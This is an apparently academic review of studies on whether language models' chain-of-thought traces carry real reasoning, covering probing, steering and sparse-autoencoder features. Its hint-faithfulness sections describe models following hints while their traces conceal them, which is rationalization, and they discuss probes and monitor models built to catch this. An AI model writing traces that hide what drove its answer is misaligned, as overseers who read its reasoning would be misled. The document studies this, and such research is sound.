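The network trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct path. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on the familiar mazes to 99.5%, but it still wrote no valid traces. When the network trained on correct traces found a correct path on those mazes, it had written a valid trace first 97.7% of the time. In another experiment, on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct paths followed a valid trace.

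Nothing in training encouraged the swapped network to put information about the current maze into its trace, so the text presumably didn't carry intermediate results and the network found the path in its activations. Accuracy dipped when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them, so they suggest that the traces need to be consistent rather than meaningful. They got largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing language model on the mazes. This shows that a model can learn to use an irrelevant trace, but not that models trained in the usual way do so. In the medical calculations, the content of the trace made a large difference, which suggests that they don't.

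Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw a broader conclusion, that researchers should stop calling this text reasoning or thinking. They are not asking whether it resembles human reasoning, but whether it leads to the solution in any logically interpretable way. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so there is no guarantee that the steps before it are valid, and words such as "aha" may simply imitate the way people write. On their proposal, the steps are an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader:

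P(correct answer given task + added text) > P(correct answer given task alone)

They also ran an experiment in which people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers.

The warning about trust is sound, but the argument from training is less convincing. If a model relies on its written steps to reach the answer, a wrong step will often lead to a wrong answer and no reward, so rewarding correct answers puts some pressure on the steps to be correct. The objection also applies only to the written text. If a network solves more than 80% of unfamiliar mazes, its internal computation may be reasoning even when its written trace is invalid.

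### Hints that the trace leaves out

To test whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. If the model chooses A only when given the hint, the hint changed its answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four requirements for a faithful trace: its steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must leave out nothing decisive, and they must describe the influences correctly. A trace that omits the hint fails the third requirement, even if the answer depends on the steps it does include.

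Macar and colleagues found that many reasoning traces influence a model's answer even though they don't mention a hint the model followed. They selected 40 questions on which a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", made a reasoning model at least ten percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, they took a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it, pasted the beginning of the trace under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often.

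They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint influences which facts the model brings up and whether it rechecks a step, and these choices then influence the answer. If the model had simply chosen B and then written steps that played no part in the choice, it is hard to see why those steps would lead the same model to B without the hint. The traces therefore help to produce the answer even though they are unfaithful.

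### Answers in the activations before the steps

Cox and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations just before the first written step. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were at least 0.99 on the anachronism and social questions, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on the logic questions, where the written steps had also improved accuracy the most. The models seem to have often worked out their answers to the logic questions while writing.

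The team then steered the models along the direction the probe had found. This usually changed more answers than steering along a random direction of the same size, and the written steps changed to match. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When steered towards "plausible", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and reached the opposite answer. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow.

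Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same pattern in reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool, such as a search engine. Their probes predicted the decision before the first written token, with a score above 0.9 for both models and both benchmarks. Steering at the strongest setting reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. When a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available function set the volume, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't play songs. The steered model wrote out reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

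The steered traces are clear examples of justification, since the researchers know what pushed the model towards its conclusion. They are weaker evidence about what happens without steering. Both teams kept adding the direction while the model wrote, so the experiments show that the direction influences the answer, but not that the activations before the first step had already determined it. Many of the tool decisions are also easy. A person would immediately see that a volume control doesn't match a song request, and might still spell out why.

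Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions using two large reasoning models. At successive points in the trace, they predicted the final answer with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking a separate model whether the text so far had settled on an answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, long before the text revealed the answer. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's rate of improvement and that of the model reading the text was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The difference between the two tests was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

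They also stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, which cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because the models did about as well without the remaining steps.

Their results also bear on the "aha" moments that Kambhampati and colleagues dismiss. Phrases that signal a realisation or a change of mind appeared almost only in traces where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, which suggests that they are not just a borrowed style. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether the phrase and the shift occurred at the same point.

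In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) also trained probes to predict, before the first step, whether a hint would change the model's answer, using traces that never mentioned the hint. The probes scored from 0.65 to 0.82. A small monitoring model that read the whole trace scored about as well on a related task. The probes may be detecting that the model is unsure, and therefore easy to sway, rather than that it has already chosen the hinted answer. In one model, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace, close to chance accuracy in the middle, and 95% accuracy near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, probes could identify the hinted option even when the model resisted the hint, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the model used it.

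A probe's success at predicting the answer can also reflect only the word the model is about to write, not a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes at moments when a model was about to mention a wrong option before it had mentioned the right one. From the same activations, the probes identified the upcoming option 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 18.6%. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, and right 85.7% of the time one token before. With another model, a different kind of probe and MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to identify than the upcoming option. The problem matters most for probes in the middle of a trace, because before the first step the answer is usually many tokens away and the next word is a less likely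 explanation.

Probes can't detect some decisions until late in the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose between acting and abstaining. Probes one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the trace scored 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end of the trace, they scored 0.98.

### Which tasks need the steps

Wang uses evidence of this kind, along with steering experiments in which models reason without being asked for steps, to argue that researchers should look for reasoning mainly in the activations. He compares this view with two others, that reasoning takes place mainly in the visible text, and that most of the improvement comes from extra computation of any kind. He tested an approach based on each view on several benchmarks, giving each the same computing budget. Methods that act on the activations did best on grade-school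 word problems, by 1.9 percentage points. Written steps did best on questions that combine facts from several documents, by 2.3 points, and extra search did best on competition mathematics, by 3.4 points. No approach was clearly best on programming problems.

These margins are small, and the multi-document result is unsurprising because Wang designed that task to require a visible plan. His tests on the word problems are more informative. Disabling the activations he had identified reduced accuracy by 8.6 points more than a comparable disruption elsewhere, and corrupting the text while keeping those activations did less damage than disrupting the activations while keeping the text. Wang presents his view only as a default that further evidence could overturn. The contrast between activations and text is also easy to overstate, because activations produce every token and each token changes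 the activations that follow.

Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain why written reasoning helps. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a game with four buttons, one of which usually lit up red while the others did so half of the time. Players pressed buttons for several rounds and then named the odd one out. Longer written reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor choices of button by only 3.0. The team counted tokens in one model, which used more of them to choose buttons than to draw the conclusion. If only the amount of computation mattered, longer reasoning should have improved its button choices more than its conclusions.

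The steps are most likely to carry the computation when the model can't get the answer in a single pass, as with difficult science questions, long deductions and problems where it has to choose a plan. Justification is most common when the model can recall or judge the answer immediately, as with anachronisms, social norms and easy factual questions. A partial report is plausible for problems in between, such as short word problems, where a model may compute the result internally and write out something similar. Which problems need written steps also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that on the same MMLU questions, larger models' answers were easier to read at the start of the trace, so a large model may not need steps for a problem that a small model has to work through in writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that traces tend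 to be faithful when the model needs them to do well.

### Unfaithful reports and human explanations

People are also unreliable when they explain why they reached a conclusion. Kambhampati and colleagues, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, write that explanations given afterwards serve to teach or persuade, and may reveal little about the thinking that came before. A doctor who recognises a rash immediately may give a student a list of symptoms that played no part in her own diagnosis. Few people would conclude that she hadn't reasoned, but on Boghossian's account she didn't reason from that list, because the symptoms on it didn't help to produce her belief.

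The comparison has limits, because a chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it. In that respect it is more like rough notes than an explanation. Someone may need her notes to solve a problem, and they may still mislead other readers. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the written steps are an important part of the process that leads to the answer but not a faithful explanation of the computation, even though they sometimes read as a logical argument.

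An unfaithful trace is poor evidence of how a model got its answer, but it doesn't by itself show that the model isn't reasoning. That depends on the hidden process. If the model chose A because an expert recommended it, it may have made a sensible inference from the expert's opinion and then given an explanation that conceals it. Similarly, when researchers trace a calculation inside a model and find a different method from the one the model describes, the unreported method may still be a general one.

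The steered model that called Messi a basketball player is a harder case for anyone who thinks that models reason. Its premise fits its conclusion, and a reader would take the premise as the reason for the conclusion. But steering had already pushed the model towards the conclusion, and the model produced the premise to fit. On Boghossian's account, the model did not infer the conclusion from that premise, however good the argument looks. People sometimes rationalise in the same way, and we don't conclude from this that they never reason.

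## Steering reasoning on, off and between strategies

When researchers steered a model into calling Messi a basketball player, they pushed it towards a particular answer. Steering can also change whether a model writes any steps, and what kind of steps it writes. In experiments of this second kind, the added direction contains nothing about the problem. If a model solves more problems with the direction added, the ability to solve them was presumably already in the weights, though it is harder to tell what the direction switched on.

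### One feature at the first token

He and colleagues used 1,000 GSM8K training questions to shortlist features that differ between the direct and step-by-step prompts, measuring each feature at the first token of the answer. They then steered each shortlisted feature on its own and kept the ones that consistently helped. This selects features partly for their effect on the answers, so we should expect some gain on GSM8K, and other benchmarks are a better test.

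For Llama-3.1-8B, the team settled on a single feature. They steered it only at the first generated token, replacing its raw value *a* with

a + α × (average size of a)

where α was 15. Adding a fixed amount, instead of multiplying, works even when the feature is off. The unaltered model then wrote the rest of the answer. The team also used one feature for the larger Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model.

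The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) |
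| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |

Steering closed most of the gap between the two prompts in every model, even in the Qwen models, whose direct prompt included a marker for turning thinking off. Steering randomly chosen features of Llama-3.1-8B gave an average accuracy of only 26.1%, so an arbitrary disturbance does not produce the same gain.

The gains were smaller on the BBH puzzles about the order of three objects. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 50.8% to 61.6%, while the step-by-step prompt reached 77.2%. Llama-3.3-70B, which already scored 94%, did not improve. But a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 41.6% to 96.4%.

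The team repeated the search with questions from the other two benchmarks and found a somewhat different set of features each time. Of the top 25 features for each benchmark, GSM8K shared about five with GPQA and four with BBH, while GPQA and BBH shared about eleven. Features found with GPQA questions still improved scores on GSM8K and BBH, though not on GPQA itself.

### What the written steps contribute

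He and colleagues describe reasoning as an internal mechanism that either a prompt or a feature can trigger. A simpler explanation is that steering changes the first word, so the model starts explaining instead of answering, and the written steps then affect the answer as they would after a step-by-step prompt. In the earlier example with two numbers, steering did no more than this.

The lengths of the answers favour the simpler explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's steered answers grew from 17 tokens to 83, long enough to multiply six by eight and subtract six. The timing of the steering also supports this explanation. When the team steered the feature after the first token, the benefit dropped sharply and soon almost disappeared. Some direct answers end after about three tokens, so by then the number is usually already settled.

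The older recipe for steering vectors uses the whole average difference between the two prompts. In Qwen3-4B, steering with this vector changed neither the length of the answers to GSM8K nor their accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lengthened the answers to 88 tokens and raised accuracy to 68.4%, nearly as high as with the single feature. He and colleagues conclude that sparse features isolate reasoning more cleanly. But the results also suggest that a vector helps roughly to the extent that it gets the model to write. A small exception was BBH, where the older kind of vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.8% to 56% although its answers stayed at three tokens.

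A more direct test would be to leave the activations unchanged, begin the answer with "Let", and measure how much accuracy improves. If accuracy reached 73%, the feature would be little more than a way to choose the first word. It might fall short, because later tokens can draw on the steered activation through attention, so steering could affect more than the first word. He and colleagues don't report such a test.

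The team also points out that steered answers are often much shorter than prompted ones. Llama-3.3-70B got 88.8% of the problems right with an average of 53 tokens when steered, and 96.1% with 268 tokens when prompted to reason step by step. The prompt asks for an analysis of the given information, then intermediate conclusions, then a closing sentence in a fixed form. Much of the text that the steered answers leave out may be padding, and 53 tokens are still enough for several sums, so the shorter answers don't show that the model did more of the work without writing it out.

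He and colleagues tested whether the feature just reflects a step-by-step format. They told Llama-3.1-8B to restate each problem using words like "First", "Next" and "Therefore", to do no calculations, and then to give the answer. The feature was even less active under this prompt than under the direct prompt. Prompts that told the model to think carefully, or to explain how it got the answer, activated the feature about as strongly as the step-by-step prompt, or more strongly. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't simply respond to the layout, but it doesn't establish that the feature detects reasoning. The imitation prompt forbids calculation, so the feature could still reflect an instruction to work something out, or that the model is about to begin its response with a word such as "Let's".

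Step-by-step prompts also probably don't normally work by activating this feature. The team recorded the feature's highest value in the first 20 tokens of each answer to 200 GSM8K questions. The average was 0.10 (standard deviation 0.41) under the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 under the direct prompt. Since the value can't be negative, it was probably at or near zero for most questions, even with the step-by-step prompt. The correlation between the feature and the type of prompt was only 0.14, and the feature did not predict which answers were right. He and colleagues interpret the feature as a sign that the model is entering a reasoning mode, not as a measure of how well it reasons, but these figures suggest that the model usually enters that mode without it.

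### Removing the features

If these features matter for reasoning, suppressing them should make a model worse at problems that require reasoning. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the step-by-step prompt and subtracted the contribution of 25 features at layer 29 while the model processed the prompt and generated its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the average answer grew from 421 tokens to 479. On BBH, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%. The team concludes that long answers are not enough for reliable reasoning, and that the features contribute something beyond length.

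Suppression seems to have done more than remove the benefit of reasoning, because accuracy fell far below what the same model scored when it answered directly without suppression (34.5% on GSM8K and 83.2% on BBH). The model may have written bad steps and then followed them, much as GPT-OSS-20B followed a weaker model's steps for medical calculations. Or suppression may have damaged abilities that have little to do with reasoning, such as keeping track of the numbers in the question.

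Suppressing 25 random features in the same way would help decide between these possibilities. The team tested random features only for steering, at a single token, which is a much milder intervention than removing 25 features throughout. They also adjusted the suppression strength separately for each benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to the chosen features.

A limit on output length may have added to the fall. He and colleagues state no limit, but Qwen3-4B's step-by-step answers on GPQA averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, and Qwen3-0.6B's averaged 508 with a standard deviation of 18. Lengths that uniform suggest that a limit of about 512 tokens cut off most of the answers. A model gets no credit if its answer is cut off before it chooses an option, which would explain why four of the six models scored between 15.6% and 20.7% on GPQA with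 the step-by-step prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The same limit would affect how to interpret the other results. He and colleagues suggest that steering doesn't help on GPQA because the questions depend little on multi-step reasoning. But the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens per question, improved from 34.3% to 41.4% with steering and to 42.9% with the step-by-step prompt. The other models may have needed more tokens. Suppression did not lower Qwen3-4B's GPQA score, but that score was already below chance and had little room to fall. If the limit also applied to GSM8K, where the average was 479 tokens, many of the suppressed answers may have stopped before reaching a conclusion.

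A 512-token limit can't explain everything, however. Answer lengths on BBH varied so much that some answers must have been far longer than 512 tokens, so the limit was evidently higher for that benchmark. Accuracy still fell by 36 points, while the average answer became shorter. Removing these features harms the model on a task that needs several steps, although the experiment doesn't show that they perform the reasoning.

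### Between recall and reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction by contrasting questions instead of prompts. They used GPT-4o to rate questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, on a scale from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). They added word problems from datasets such as GSM8K to the reasoning group, and factual questions and Chinese humanities questions to the recall group. For four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they averaged the activations at the end of the questions in each group and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

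The resulting direction separated the two groups across subjects and languages before the model had written anything. In Llama-3-8B, a question's position along this direction correlated with GPT-4o's rating at 0.84. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both recall and reasoning, lay near the middle.

The team then steered towards the reasoning side on reasoning questions and towards the recall side on factual ones, after tuning the steering strength on separate questions. Gemma2-9B improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the recall part. On GSM8K, the gains were between 0.8 and 4.1 percentage points. In one example, Llama-3-8B was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another. Before steering, it wrote that the wavelength is a quarter as long, so the speed must also be a quarter as great. After steering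 towards recall, it correctly wrote that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency.

This is an odd example of better recall, because the error in the first answer is a bad inference. A wave with a quarter of the wavelength and four times the frequency has the same speed. The example comes from a set of 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's rating. Steering raised accuracy on these from zero to 21%. But any change that makes a model answer differently will correct some answers in a set that contains only wrong ones, so this increase is weak evidence without a comparison.

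A test on GSM-Symbolic is more relevant to whether models reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues made this dataset by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. When Hong and colleagues steered models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. Very slight steering away from reasoning even improved accuracy on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models relied less on reasoning for the originals because they had seen GSM8K in training and partly remembered the answers.

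This would be a useful way to tell a remembered answer from a calculated one, but the result has other possible explanations. GSM-Symbolic contains larger numbers than the original problems, as Długosz and colleagues found, and any disturbance might do more harm to harder arithmetic. It is also unclear whether one direction "mediates" the balance between recall and reasoning. The team has clearly found a direction that distinguishes kinds of question, but a model could represent the difference between a physics problem and a question about a capital city without having two separate modes for answering them.

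### Steering particular strategies

Reasoning models write out steps without steering, but researchers can use steering to change which steps they write. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in the models' answers to 500 tasks by behaviour, such as expressing uncertainty, trying out an example, adding a fact or backtracking (giving up one approach for another). The team computed a steering vector for each behaviour by subtracting the overall average activation from the average over the labelled passages and the token just before them.

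On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally made that behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common. One task asks for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, the model soon began to calculate. With the vector for adding knowledge, it first stated that a deck has four suits of 13 cards each and that 39 cards aren't hearts. Venhoff and colleagues measured only how often each behaviour occurred, not whether the answers improved, so the experiment shows control over the style of reasoning more than over its quality.

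Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, did measure accuracy. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions and chose ten words, like "perhaps" and "alternatively", that are much more common in the traces. They then searched an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for features that are active around these words. From 200 candidates, they hand-picked 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

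Steering most of these features had little effect on accuracy. On MATH500, nine features improved it by at least half a percentage point, and eight reduced it by up to four points. The best result came from a feature linked to uncertainty, which raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 53.3% to 66.7%. The average trace became slightly shorter, so longer traces can't explain the gain. But the gain is four more correct answers out of 30, and this feature was the best of seven that the team tested on these problems. The same feature added three points on GPQA. Another feature shortened the traces and lowered the GPQA score from 50% to 46.5%.

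Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, selected features by how well they control a reasoning strategy. They studied five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking a result in another way, and exploring a hypothesis. They first kept only features that raise the scores of words typical of the strategy, which ruled out more than 99% of the autoencoder's features. They then steered each remaining feature and asked GPT-4o whether the continuation showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered one.

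In the final test, three language models judged the results. On AIME problems, steering succeeded in 76% of cases on average across two reasoning models, compared with 62% for vectors made by averaging activations, 43% for written instructions inserted into the trace, and 41% for directly raising the scores of the typical words. The team also reports that redirecting a model from a mistaken path can correct its answer, and that this raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

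Steering with these features works better than raising the scores of a short list of words, which suggests that the features do more than insert a few stock phrases. However, Fang and colleagues steer at the last layer, where almost no computation remains, so their vectors act almost directly on the scores for the next token. The features may work better because each can raise or lower the scores of thousands of tokens by different amounts. The model then continues from what it has written, so if it has just written that it should check the result, it will probably do so. Steering does control the course of a solution, but most of that control may come through the text the model writes, as with "Let".

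### What reasoning training adds

The models in these strategy experiments had already learned to write long traces. Base models rarely backtrack or question their own results, so training might have given the reasoning models new abilities or taught them to use ones the base models already had. Steering can help distinguish these possibilities, because researchers can take a direction from one model and add it to the other.

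*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares steering vectors for backtracking from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and from the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's traces. Both models read the same traces. The team used their activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking step, usually near the start of the previous sentence, to make a vector for each model. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction.

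Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as adding its own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. When the team converted the base model's vector into token scores, it didn't favour words like "wait", so the later layers must have transformed it into something that did. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and that training taught the model to respond to it by changing course.

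What the direction represents is unknown. It was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack and inactive in some where it did, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. Adding random noise to the activations also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though the vector had a larger effect. The measure would miss a base model that changed its approach without writing "wait" or "hmm", and the study covered only one pair of models. Galichin and colleagues studied the same reasoning model and report that their features appear only after reasoning training. The two findings are compatible if the base model has the raw material for backtracking but lacks the features that respond to it.

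*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* makes a broader claim and tests it on whole problems. The researchers built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while a reasoning model reads along. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the reasoning model's activations into categories of step, such as breaking down the problem, calculating or stating the answer. At selected tokens, the program adds the vector for the current category to the base model's activations. The weights of the base model don't change. The team measures success as the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

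gap recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the hybrids recovered on average about 76% of the gap when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, and about 11% when it was trained on another model's traces. The 11% average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Without it, the average is about 8%.

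In one MATH500 problem, for example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| for a quadratic *ax*² + *bx* + *c* that stays between −1 and 1 for all *x* from 0 to 1. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried specific values. With *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1, it reached the correct answer, 17. The base model on its own got the problem wrong. The program steered the hybrid at about 12% of its tokens.

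The base model wrote the algebra, so it evidently can carry out steps of this kind. But it had a lot of help from the reasoning model, which processes the solution so far and whose activations determine when to steer and towards which kind of step. Similarly, a teacher who says "check that" only when a pupil has made a mistake would improve the pupil's marks without telling her any answers, even if she could never have spotted the mistakes herself. Deciding when to check a result may require working out that it looks wrong, which is a large part of solving the problem.

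In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, the researchers argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors alone, but the sequence of choices can carry much more. If the program steers 36 tokens of a 300-token solution and picks one of ten categories each time, its choices could convey up to 36 × log₂ 10, or about 120 bits. Specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only ten bits. Nobody has suggested that the reasoning model sends answers in code. The calculation shows only that the small number of vectors doesn't rule out substantial guidance.

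The vectors also come from the reasoning model. In the 2026 version, the base model processes the reasoning model's traces. Wherever the base model's most likely next token differs from the one in the trace, training adjusts the vectors to favour the trace's token. The traces come from nearly 10,000 questions. About half of these are from the same collection of competition problems as MATH500, though the team excluded the test problems. The base model's weights stay fixed, but the hybrid has had some training in mathematics.

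The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. In the 2026 experiments, the reasoning models were told to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids received only the question. The researchers did this to make sure that any reasoning came from steering and not from the prompt. But a base model might have closed part of the gap with a step-by-step prompt alone, as models did in He and colleagues' experiments. Some of the 76% may therefore come from the familiar benefit of writing out steps.

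The October version did use a step-by-step prompt, for both the base models and the hybrids. In its main result, on MATH500, help from QwQ-32B raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 63.4% to 84.4%. This closed 91% of the gap to QwQ-32B's own score of 86.4%. Hybrids based on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models that had learned from R1's traces closed 57% to 58% of the gap. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. Their only model trained with reinforcement learning was QwQ-32B, which the later version lists as having had both kinds of training.

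In that first version, the reasoning model influenced the wording as well as the timing of the steering. At each steered token, the program tried several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The method also used a general vector, trained on random stretches of the reasoning model's traces. With this vector alone, the base model reached 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Choosing the categories at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. Using the right vector at the right moment therefore mattered, but more than half of the recovery didn't depend on choosing between kinds of step.

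The 2026 version drops the general vector and uses a small network to set the steering strength from the base model's activations. It adds four models trained by reinforcement learning, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The claim about reinforcement learning therefore has better evidence than before, but the claim about models trained on traces has lost most of its support. QwQ-32B's result must also have fallen far below its earlier 91% if the 11% average includes it. The change of method may explain some of the decline, since the reasoning model no longer helps pick the tokens.

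There are other reasons to think the two kinds of training might differ. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already writes at least occasionally, so it is well suited to teaching the model to use its existing skills more often and at better times. A model that learns from R1's traces copies a much larger model, and may pick up methods and knowledge that its own base model lacked. Ward and colleagues' reasoning model was trained in this second way. Its base model already had a direction for backtracking, but that direction had no effect until training changed how the rest of the network responded to it.

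## Whether "reasoning features" track reasoning

Researchers usually call something a reasoning feature because it is more active on worked solutions than on other text, or because steering it makes a model write out steps. But worked solutions are full of words like "wait" and "therefore". A feature that responded only to "wait" would still separate them from newspaper articles, and steering it could make a model write "wait" and then, having written it, go back over its work. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how many supposed reasoning features are of this kind. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

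1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
2. It does not become active on other text merely because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To find candidate reasoning features, they compared excerpts of web text with excerpts from two collections of written reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. Each excerpt had at most 64 tokens. For every feature, they took the highest value in each excerpt and computed Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages for reasoning and web text divided by the standard deviation. The 100 features with the largest *d* became the candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations, covering six models, several layers, both collections and two other ways of ranking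 the features.

Choosing features by their highest value favours those that spike on a single word. Mathematics solutions also differ from web text in subject as well as in reasoning, so some of the chosen features may track the subject. The choice also depended heavily on the collection of texts. In the Gemma-3 models, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32, although a feature for reasoning in general ought to appear in both.

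### Cue words in ordinary text

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted some into web text, typically three in a 64-token excerpt. They tried eight methods, such as adding the tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing existing words. For each method, they computed *d* between 500 excerpts with the tokens and 500 without, then kept the largest of the eight results. A *d* of at least 0.8 counted as a large effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as small. They called features below 0.2 context-dependent.

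Some of the results, as the number of features out of 100:

| Model and layer | Collection | Large | Medium | Small | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Llama-8B trained on R1's traces, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | General | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |
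| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The team reports that 45% to 90% of candidates activate when a few tokens are inserted. That range covers the 14 main configurations; across all 22, it is 43% to 96%. It also includes small effects, for which "activate" overstates the change. If the values followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a random excerpt with the tokens had a higher value than one without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tokens had no effect. Large effects account for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations, and for only 1% to 8% in the two Gemma-2 models.

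A good detector of reasoning might respond a little to "therefore", since the word is some evidence of reasoning. Small effects are therefore only weak evidence against a feature. Large effects are much stronger evidence against it, because a few words out of context are not an argument. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, however, a minority of strong responses probably produced much of the rise in the mean. Inserting the tokens raised the mean value from 417 to 550, almost the 558 that the features reached on reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

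Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure of how widely a feature draws on the preceding text, which needs no inserted tokens. They calculate how strongly each earlier token influences a feature's value, turn these influences into shares *p* that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

*H* is 0 if one token has all the influence and 7 if 128 tokens share it equally. Features with a higher *H* tended to react less to inserted tokens (a correlation of −0.46), so the division between token-driven and context-dependent features is probably not just a product of the insertion method. A high *H* doesn't show that a feature tracks reasoning, since a feature for legal documents would also draw on many tokens.

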